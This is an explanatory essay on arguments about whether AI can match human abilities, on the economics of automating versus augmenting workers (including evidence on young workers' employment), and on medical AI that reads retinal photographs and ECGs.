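LeCun and Hassabis are closer on this than their exchange suggests. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, both said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. They differ about timing. LeCun has called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional, while The Decoder reports that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years. In the same article, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says that AI still cannot learn from experience.

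### A claimed proof that machines can't learn to be human-like

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that a machine would need an astronomical amount of time or data to learn human abilities from data. The paper grants that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist in principle. But it concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

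They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real laboratory. Ingenia can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. The resulting program only has to be slightly more human-like than random behaviour. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, *Bₛ* the set that people might show in situation *s*, and *A*(*s*) what the program does. The program has to satisfy

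Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *n* is the length of a situation's description, and *ε*(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. If five out of a hundred possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to succeed slightly more often. She doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

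The paper's theorem is that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, for example, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰.

The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces examples with yes-or-no labels. Either a small, fast program exists that predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the puzzle is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this puzzle is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could give it examples from the puzzle, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat this several times. If any of these programs beat chance, a perfect program would have to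 exist. If none did, a perfect program almost certainly would not exist. Ingenia's method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, which is a contradiction, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step where Ingenia's method receives the puzzle's examples. Her method only had to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that look nothing like human behaviour. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those. The proof establishes that no method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s.

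To show how much is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that training a program to recognise those photographs is intractable, yet researchers did it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than mid-grey.

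Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that this behaviour is hard to learn. One idea is to use complicated procedures that people can carry out, such as codes that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from inputs and outputs alone. A patient person could apply such a code by hand. Guerzhoy answers that people do this with pen and paper, and that learning gets easier if the data include the written steps. Computer code for such procedures probably exists already, so it could be in a model's training data. Any real learning method also has inductive biases, and some of them may suit human behaviour, as certain networks suit photographs.

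Guerzhoy argues only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned, without claiming that it can. The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof, has since published his critique.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* rejects this kind of argument because complexity theory is mainly about fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. Real tasks have a fixed size, and a solution that works for most cases may be good enough. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that planning is intractable in the worst case, but this argument has the same problem, since delivery companies still plan routes every morning.

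Even if the proof were sound, it would cover only imitating people, which is Ingenia's task. A chess program beats Carlsen without playing the moves he would, and a medical AI should cure patients without reproducing doctors' mistakes. A machine could behave unlike a person in countless situations and still do most human work better than people do.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that speak. If it is intractable for any physical process to produce such creatures, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, or the widely held assumption in computer science that some problems are much harder to solve than to check is false. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that creating such minds is intractable by any route. But it doesn't show that a machine can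 learn human abilities from recordings of what people say and do, because evolution had billions of years and creatures with bodies.

### Bodies, tacit knowledge and social life

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments depend on whether a model can learn an ability from a feasible amount of data. Long before language models existed, philosophers raised a version of this worry by arguing that the most important human knowledge is never written down.

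Hubert Dreyfus made the argument famous in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI researchers then wrote programs that applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Dreyfus, drawing on the philosophers Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, argued that skilled people don't work like this. An experienced driver sees at once that a ball rolling into the road matters and that a passing cloud doesn't. A rule-based program would need another rule to pick out the relevant facts, then a rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end. In Dreyfus's view, people avoid this problem because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world in which some things already matter to them.

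The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument in a 2020 article, *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. By then, neural networks had replaced rules in much of AI and could learn some tacit skills, which people have but can't fully explain. Fjelland still thought AGI would not be achieved, because computers don't grow up, belong to a culture or act among other people as humans do. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that the brain is a complex system whose behaviour keeps changing with its surroundings, that mathematics can't model such systems well enough to reproduce them, and that machines will therefore never hold a conversation as people do.

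Language models are a problem for all four. Researchers used to test common sense with Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the program has to work out whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The test seemed to require experience of packing things, but language models learned to pass it from text, without anyone writing the rules by hand. Dreyfus was right that rules would not be enough, but his problem of relevance turned out to be at least partly learnable from text. Landgrebe and Smith can still maintain that fluent conversation isn't real understanding, and they may be right, but a machine can do a person's job without an accurate model of that person's brain.

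Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models already have human-level intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they call this conclusion straightforward once one removes certain confusions and makes fair comparisons. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the article but disagree, because they don't think language alone is enough. They prefer a test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

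Robots are better evidence for the sceptics. In late 2025, LeCun said that they still could not do what any cat can do. Driving is the main exception, since Waymo's driverless cars run on public roads. In *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant cites Waymo's published crash data as proof that machines can take over much human work without AGI. He concedes that Waymo made the problem easier by keeping its cars within chosen areas. Another participant does not trust such claims from companies that need to attract investors. Both could be right, since a car that drives safely in several mapped cities has learned a physical skill, but this does not show that it could drive anywhere.

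If robots fall short because text contains too little about weight, friction and balance, then cameras, touch sensors and practice could supply what is missing. LeCun's world models are an attempt to do this, an approach consistent with half of Dreyfus's argument but not with his conclusion. If Fjelland is right that skill requires a human upbringing and a place in a culture, more sensors will not help. Fjelland's claim is most convincing for work in which being human is part of the service, such as comforting the dying, and much less convincing for making coffee.

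### When ability is not the bottleneck

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different kind of objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Goldfeder and colleagues place them in a third camp, which expects AI to have major effects but rejects the extreme forecasts of both doom and utopia. Even technologies as important as electricity and the internet are "normal" in the essay's sense, because people stayed in control of them and took decades to work out what to do with them.

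Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. Hospitals, courts and power stations have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators want evidence. If a new drug takes one year to design and nine years to test and approve, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the total from ten years to nine.

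Taken alone, this is an objection to forecasts about the economy, not about ability. An AI could outdo every drug designer and still have to wait nine years. The forecasts that Grace and colleagues collected don't cover adoption, so slow adoption would not contradict them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make two arguments about ability itself. They argue that much of what an organisation knows exists only in its habits and its employees' heads, so AI developers can learn it only by putting systems to work there. Slow adoption would therefore also slow their learning. They also think people are already close to the limit at some tasks, because chance determines so much of the outcome. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. If they are right, even a far more intelligent machine would beat people at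 such tasks only slightly.

Critics at the AI Futures Project, which published the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, reply that AI does not spread like electric motors. People began using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to redesign anything. A capable enough AI could also handle much of its own adoption by learning a firm's software and procedures as a new employee would. AI research hardly depends on adoption, because the company that builds the model is also its first user. METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports this last point, although the company still has to buy and install computing power for its experiments.

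The two sides have since narrowed their disagreement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a late 2025 article by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, states that AI will remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. The two sides still disagree about how likely that is. They agree that AI may soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks yet regularly fail at mundane tasks that people do without thinking.

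## The economic case for AI that complements people

Unlike the sceptics, Brynjolfsson expected in *The Turing Trap* that machine intelligence would become powerful and widespread. But he thought that building it to imitate people would waste much of its value and leave most people weaker.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson imagines that 3,500 years ago Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines that did all the work of ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, repairing carts and chanting over the sick. The Greeks could live at leisure, but their health and living standards would be far below ours, because even a free and unlimited supply of goods like clay pots has limited value.

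If a household spends a tenth of its income on pots, making pots free saves it that tenth. It may also use more pots, but each extra one is worth less than the last. The value of a vaccine isn't limited by the cost of the old work, because no amount of pottery or chanting could have produced one. Brynjolfsson argues that most of the value economies have created since ancient times came from new goods and services, and he notes that about 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

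This argument assumes that the list of tasks stays fixed. Daedalus's machines do every job except his own, which is inventing. If they could also invent, they might eventually produce the vaccine, and the limit would disappear. Brynjolfsson's example is therefore a good argument against using AI only to copy existing work, but a much weaker one against AI that can do research.

The "trap" in his title is that people who lose their bargaining power to software also lack the means to win it back. Historically, most of what a business needed to know was in its workers' heads. Nobody else could own that knowledge, so employers had to pay workers for it and listen to them. Software that contains the same knowledge has an owner, who can copy it and no longer needs the workers.

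Brynjolfsson uses free trade to explain why he distrusts promises to share the gains from AI. Economists once proposed that the winners from trade compensate the losers. In his account, the winners gained power and then didn't keep their side of the bargain.

He thinks three groups have too much incentive to automate. For researchers, copying a human ability is a safe project because people already show that the task is possible and useful. Managers can replace a worker with a machine without redesigning the business, and they can measure the savings immediately. Policymakers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on labour income and 20% on long-term capital gains. Employers who cut jobs also don't pay for the damage to the surrounding community, so automation can profit the firm even when it costs society more than it saves.

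Brynjolfsson also compares two firms that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second yields much less tax. This comparison is a little unfair, since the first firm also creates the wages that the government taxes. The difference in tax rates is better evidence for his point.

### A job with two tasks

Whether automation hurts a worker depends on what remains of the job. Suppose 100 surveyors check houses for wasted energy. Each survey takes an hour of inspection and an hour of writing, so a surveyor completes four in an eight-hour day. Customers pay $100 per survey, so a surveyor with no other costs earns $400 a day. Then AI starts writing the reports for $10 each. A surveyor can now complete eight surveys a day and earn 8 × (*P* − 10), where *P* is the new price in dollars.

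If only these 100 people know how to inspect a house, their pay depends on demand. Together they can now do 800 surveys a day instead of 400. Each surveyor earns $560 a day if households will buy all 800 at $80 each, but $240 if the price has to fall to $40. At $60, they earn the same as before.

Now suppose that writing the report was the hard part and anyone can learn to inspect a house in a week. People who earn $200 a day elsewhere will become surveyors as long as surveying pays more. Their competition pushes the price of a survey down to $35, at which a surveyor also earns $200 a day. Strong demand then creates more jobs without raising pay.

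| Daily pay with AI (before: $400) | Strong demand for extra surveys | Weak demand for extra surveys |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the 100 can inspect** | $560 | $240 |
| **Anyone can learn to inspect** | $200, with many more surveyors | $200, with few more surveyors |

The AI is the same in all four cases, but it complements the original surveyors' work in only one. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the importance of scarcity with two jobs that prevent collisions. American air traffic controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year, and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both jobs save lives, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

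### The Turing Transformation

When the remaining skill is common, the original surveyors lose half their pay, but other people can now do the job. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) base their reply to Brynjolfsson on this wider access to the job.

Their model also includes a job with two tasks, one of which requires a rare skill. Output is *Y* = min(*y*₁, *y*₂), where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the amounts of each task that workers or machines complete, so neither task produces anything without the other. Without AI, firms hire only specialists, who do both tasks. AI that does the specialist task lets firms hire anyone for the other, although splitting the job makes it less efficient.

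Suppose there are 100 specialists, who each produce $100 a day and can earn up to that much, and 200 other people, who earn $60 a day elsewhere. With AI, each of the 300 produces $120 a day, of which $30 pays for the AI, so everyone can earn up to $90. The specialists may lose $10 each, but the others may gain $30. If the 100 specialists were the only workers, the most anyone could earn would fall from $100 to $90, which is the Turing Trap. Specialists can lose even if no firm adopts the AI, because an employer can threaten to adopt it when negotiating pay.

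The newcomers gain here, unlike the new surveyors, because firms run out of people to hire and have to compete for them. This depends on the generous assumption that demand is strong enough for 300 people's output to sell at the same price as 100 people's. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI's owners might have enough market power to keep the gains.

London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and then phone maps made that knowledge free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but Uber now has more than ten times as many American drivers as there were professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. In a call centre that Brynjolfsson helped to study, AI suggested replies to customers' technical questions. The newest and least productive workers improved substantially, while the best gained little or nothing.

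Computers and the internet count as augmentation because they did things no person could do, yet they mainly raised the pay of educated workers and replaced many clerks and bookkeepers. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that who gains and who loses depends on whose skills a technology replaces and whose it makes more useful, whatever its developers intended.

Acemoglu and colleagues are less impressed by ride-hailing. They calculate that American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67% of the average income in 2000 and 55% in 2018. A Turing Transformation also lasts only as long as people still do the second task, here driving, and driverless cars may now take that over too.

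Brynjolfsson concedes much of this. He says officials probably cannot define in advance which technologies augment people, so he prefers broad incentives, such as fairer taxes, to rules about particular technologies. Agrawal and colleagues also do not refute his point about ancient Greece, because they argue about who gains from automation, not about whether new goods are worth more than cheaper old ones.

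### Automation that saves very little

The economist Daron Acemoglu has long argued that workers may be hurt most by machines that are barely better than they are. He and Pascual Restrepo call such automation "so-so". If a cashier costs $20 an hour and a machine does the same work for $19, the cashier loses her job and the shop saves $1 an hour. If the machine costs $2, she still loses her job, but the shop saves $18. It can then cut its prices by much more, and customers can spend the savings on things that other people make.

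Automation can even make an economy less productive. Suppose a factory pays $30 an hour to workers who could earn $20 elsewhere, because its product is very profitable and they are hard to replace. A machine that does one worker's job for $25 an hour saves the factory $5 an hour, but the worker loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with this kind of extra pay.

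So-so automation may be temporary. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If they are right, a machine that saves a shop $1 an hour could soon save it far more. Cheaper AI would weaken this objection to automation, but it would not restore the cashier's bargaining power.

### Proposals for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Few technologies clearly qualify. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, but the electrician may earn less if the price of the work falls by more than output rises. A cable-laying robot makes the electrician's skill obsolete. A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a blood sample or a laboratory, which helps the technician but may hurt the people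 who used to do this work. Fibre-optic cabling qualifies because it created skilled work that electricians had not done before.

Acemoglu and colleagues believe AI is well suited to complementing people because a machine that works alone often has to be nearly perfect to be useful, while an adviser does not. This holds only if people catch the adviser's mistakes, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone. The argument also weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

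One example of AI that complements people is a tool from Schneider Electric that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faulty equipment. It has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but nobody has data on how it affects their pay. The evidence is better for a simple chatbot on a Chinese delivery platform, which converts between speech and text so that drivers with hearing impairments can talk to customers. These drivers used to get worse reviews than others with similar experience, and the chatbot closed the gap.

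Acemoglu and colleagues consider nine policies. In four of them, governments would use their own money and staff to buy AI that supports nurses and teachers, hire experts who can judge it, fund research into it and offer competitive prizes. Public money and staff matter a great deal in health care and education. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health spending, and public funds cover 92% of school spending. Under the other five policies, governments could tax labour and software equally, enforce competition law against dominant AI firms, loosen the licensing rules that reserve tasks for certain professions, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and give them rights over the expertise that companies use to train it.

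These policies are supposed to correct a market failure, but the evidence for one is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues say there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that market failures "may lead to" too little investment in pro-worker AI. Firms may simply find such tools less profitable or harder to build.

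Officials would also struggle to identify the right tools. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results, but not the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology and differ mainly in their purpose. A government could therefore subsidize the cleaners' assistant, only for employers to use it to monitor and dismiss workers. Equal taxation avoids this problem because nobody has to decide which tools deserve support.

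Some of the policies work against each other. Schneider trained its assistant on engineers' past reports, so stronger rights over expertise could make this kind of tool more expensive. Looser licensing would let nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do. That would be good for patients and nurses, but it is not clearly pro-worker by the proposal's definition.

AGI would be a bigger problem, because it could take over new tasks as soon as they appeared. Even if AI were better at everything, people could still rely on comparative advantage, but they would have to do the tasks where they give up the least other output. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is close. They call it foolish to treat its arrival as certain when most investments in skills are worthwhile only if AGI comes late or never.

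### How people use AI now

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to tasks in a standard American list of occupations, and sorts the conversations into automation and augmentation. In its first report, in February 2025, Anthropic classed 57% of conversations as augmentation, such as learning something or improving a draft with Claude, and 43% as automation. In September 2025, it looked at businesses that connect their own software to Claude and classed 77% of their use as automation. Businesses that build AI into their systems seem to delegate more than people who chat with it.

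Neither label shows whether Claude is a complement or a substitute in the economic sense. A copywriter who revises every draft with Claude counts as augmented, even if she now does the work of two people and her colleague has lost his job. The Index is also a poor way to find out whether people use AI for things nobody did before, because its catalogue consists of existing tasks.

### Young workers and the "Canaries" study

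*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) connects the Index to employment. Its August 2026 update uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

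They find no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. They report this as a gap of 19% (0.89 is 19% less than 1.10), up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has not adjusted in the same way.

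The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations by how much people use Claude for them overall and by the shares of that use that automate or augment work. Young workers' employment grew about ten percentage points less in occupations whose automation share was one standard deviation higher. Augmenting use was not associated with such losses, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. They suggest this is because AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have, and complements knowledge that comes from experience.

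They stress that these are descriptive patterns and don't show that AI caused the decline. In their main regressions, which use firms with records since 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. The difference falls to nine points after accounting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, and to eight after also accounting for interest rates and remote work. The eight-point difference is statistically hard to distinguish from zero. Education could explain part of the gap without AI, but if AI is best at what colleges teach, controlling for education could also remove some of AI's effect. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

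Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI explanation flawed in January, in response to an earlier version of the study. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose remote work as an alternative explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are often also the ones people can do from home, so researchers who look only at AI may also blame it for the effects of remote work. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The fall in the early-career share of new hires followed remote work more closely than AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

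Remote work could plausibly weaken junior hiring. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior hiring* (2026) explains that junior staff need more supervision and learn by working beside experienced colleagues, so they are worth less to an employer whose staff work from home. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a separate study by the economist Joshua Mask, which finds lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

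The early timing also favours remote work as an explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. But this doesn't explain why the gap for exposed young workers was still widening in June 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for remote work alone, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations falls only from 18 points to 15. Remote work also doesn't readily explain why the losses occur specifically where AI is used to automate work.

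Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't might help separate the two effects, but those that adopt it may have been planning to hire fewer graduates anyway.

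## AI for signals that people cannot perceive

When AI does something no person could do, it has no human work to copy and no job to take, at least at first. Brynjolfsson's point about ancient Greece applies here too. An AI that reads a scan as well as a doctor saves at most the doctor's fee, but the gain from finding a treatable illness in a test in which doctors saw nothing may be far larger.

The gain may also be zero, because most of what people can't perceive is of no use to anyone. So Goldfeder and colleagues count only useful tasks when they extend SAI beyond the human range. Detecting something hidden with AI is valuable only if someone is better off for it.

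People miss things for different reasons. They cannot sense some signals, such as infrared light and ultrasound. Some patterns are visible in a photograph or on a chart, but nobody has learned to recognize them. Others exist only in the relations among more measurements than anyone can keep in mind. A night-vision camera can make infrared visible without any AI. Finding a pattern that nobody has learned to recognize may require no new instrument, only a better way of learning from old pictures. Most real examples depend on both a sensor and AI, so it helps to ask how much each contributed.

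### Three numbers or two hundred

The light from a leaf or a painted wall is a mixture of wavelengths, and its spectrum is the amount of light at each one. Human colour vision depends on three types of cone cells in the eye. Each type adds up the light it catches across a broad range of wavelengths, so the eye reduces the spectrum to three numbers. A hyperspectral sensor on an aircraft or satellite might record 200 numbers, one for each narrow band of wavelengths.

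Let *Lⱼ* be the amount of light in band *j*, and let *wᵢⱼ* be the sensitivity of cone type *i* to that band. The eye registers

*cᵢ* = Σ *wᵢⱼLⱼ*, for *i* = 1, 2, 3,

where the sum runs over all the bands. Two materials with the same three values of *c* look identical, however much their spectra differ.

Suppose light is divided into just six wavelength bands, and each of the eye's three cone types adds up two neighbouring ones. One material reflects 10, 30, 20, 20, 40 and 10 units of light in the six bands, and another reflects 30, 10, 20, 20, 10 and 40. The eye gets 40, 40 and 50 from both, but a six-band sensor detects a difference in four of the bands. Real cones overlap and give some wavelengths more weight than others, but different spectra can still look identical. With 200 bands and three sums, a spectrum can vary in 197 independent ways without changing what the eye registers. Many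 of those bands usually lie in the infrared, which human cones don't detect. Living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and most green paint doesn't, so the sensor can distinguish a painted roof from a lawn of the same green.

Most of the benefit here comes from the sensor. If a geologist already knows the spectra of two minerals, a very simple program can compare them with a new measurement. AI becomes useful when damp ground, low sun or a mix of three materials in one pixel distorts the spectra, and no single band is enough to tell the minerals apart.

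### Too many relations to inspect

Even 50 measurements have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A researcher who spent a minute on each would need about 20 hours for the pairs and eight working weeks for the triples.

Looking at measurements one at a time can miss a signal that appears only when they are combined. Suppose a disease affects everyone who has a high level of exactly one of two hormones, and no one else. Each hormone is high in half the population, independently of the other. Half of the people with a high level of the first hormone are ill, and so are half of the people with a low level. The same is true of the second hormone, so the disease can be predicted perfectly from both levels but not at all from either one alone.

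People can understand a pattern like this, but not a much bigger one. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people experienced in interpreting data to read graphs in which one variable's effect depended on others. They did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. A scientist with a computer can study far more variables, but mostly a few at a time.

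Searching so many relations also turns up flukes. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 19,600 triples of pure noise would produce about 980 apparent discoveries. AI can search more relations than a person, so it can also find more flukes. Researchers therefore have to test a model on cases outside its training data.

### Age and sex in photographs of the eye

A well-known medical example uses ordinary photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) at Google trained neural networks on images from 284,335 patients and tested them on 12,026 other people from a British health study. The networks' age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

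The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, meaning that, given one man and one woman picked at random, they would rank the pair correctly 97% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. Doctors had not thought that retinal photographs contained this information in measurable form. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) later reported similar results, with an AUC of 0.95 for sex and an average error of 2.8 years for age.

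AI made the discovery with almost no new equipment. Clinics already took these photographs to check for diabetic eye disease, and specialists looked at them every day. The networks could go beyond the specialists because they trained on answers from patients' records, not on anyone's opinion of the pictures. People can train a model to find a pattern that no one has seen, as long as someone has recorded the right answers by other means.

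Predicting age and sex is the most striking result but the least useful, because a clinic already knows both. Predicting heart attacks and other major cardiac events over the next five years would be much more useful, but the AUC for that was only 0.70. A standard European risk calculator scored 0.72, and age alone scored 0.66. Some of the 0.70 probably comes from age, since the photograph reveals it. Only 150 people in the test group had such an event, too few to establish which of these methods is best. The photograph could still be useful where other information is missing. Poplin and colleagues cite an American heart registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data needed to calculate their ten-year risk, mostly because nobody had measured their cholesterol.

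The researchers also tried to find out what the networks were using to make their predictions. Eye specialists examined maps of the regions that most influenced 100 predictions for each characteristic. The maps tended to highlight blood vessels for age, smoking and blood pressure, and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, for sex. But these maps don't show what is different about those regions. They also came from smaller, less accurate networks than those behind the main results, and the larger networks may have worked differently.

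### Weak hearts and the electrocardiogram

For more than a century, the electrocardiogram (ECG) has used electrodes on the skin to record the heart's electrical activity, which no human sense can detect. Doctors can read a great deal from the trace, but they are poor at judging from it how strongly the heart pumps. The usual measure is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves with each beat. An ultrasound scan can measure it, but scans are too expensive and need too much expertise to offer to everyone.

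Attia, Kapa and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on ECGs and ultrasound results from 44,959 patients (*Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, 2019). In 52,870 other patients, it had an AUC of 0.93 for detecting an ejection fraction of 35% or less, which indicates a weak heart. It flagged 86.3% of the patients with weak hearts and correctly cleared 85.7% of the rest. Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues describe the signals that such networks detect as largely unrecognizable to people (*Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management*, 2021). Several of them also worked on the 2019 study, and the Mayo Clinic has licensed the technology to a company, so they have an interest in its success.

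Most of the alarms would be false. If 40 people in 1,000 had a weak heart, the network would flag about 35 of them and 137 people who did not have one. Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings, because patients with a normal scan but a positive AI result were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later. The network may have detected the first signs of damage or reacted to other signs of poor health. In either case, the AI allowed an old, cheap instrument to do part of the job of an expensive one.

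*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) describes EAGLE, a randomised trial of whether doctors find more weak hearts with the AI than without it. The trial included 120 primary care teams and 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure. Half of the teams saw the AI's results. Within 90 days, those teams newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction, defined as 50% or less, in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for the other teams. Among patients whom the AI flagged, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. The teams that saw the AI's results sent only about half of their flagged patients for a scan, so doctors' decisions limited what the AI could achieve.

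*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a hospital trial in Taiwan, which assigned 13,631 inpatients to care with or without AI alerts. Doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients with the alerts and 1.1% without them. They ordered no more scans overall, but scans of patients the AI flagged found a low ejection fraction 34.2% of the time with the alerts, compared with 20.2% without them. More of the flagged patients also saw a cardiologist (29.3%, compared with 23.5%), so the alerts gave specialists more work.

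The extra diagnoses did not lead to fewer deaths within 30 days. In that time, 4.3% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.5% in the other group, and the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 1.00. Thirty days is a short time for heart drugs to save lives, and Tsai and colleagues sized their trial to detect a change in diagnoses. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review, points out that neither this trial nor EAGLE was designed to test whether patients benefit.

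Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. They estimate that screening finds one extra case for every 204 people. They call the evidence highly certain in the text but rate its certainty as low in a table, because doctors knew which patients had AI results and the trials differed in their methods. The reasons for the low rating are convincing, though all three trials found effects in the same direction.

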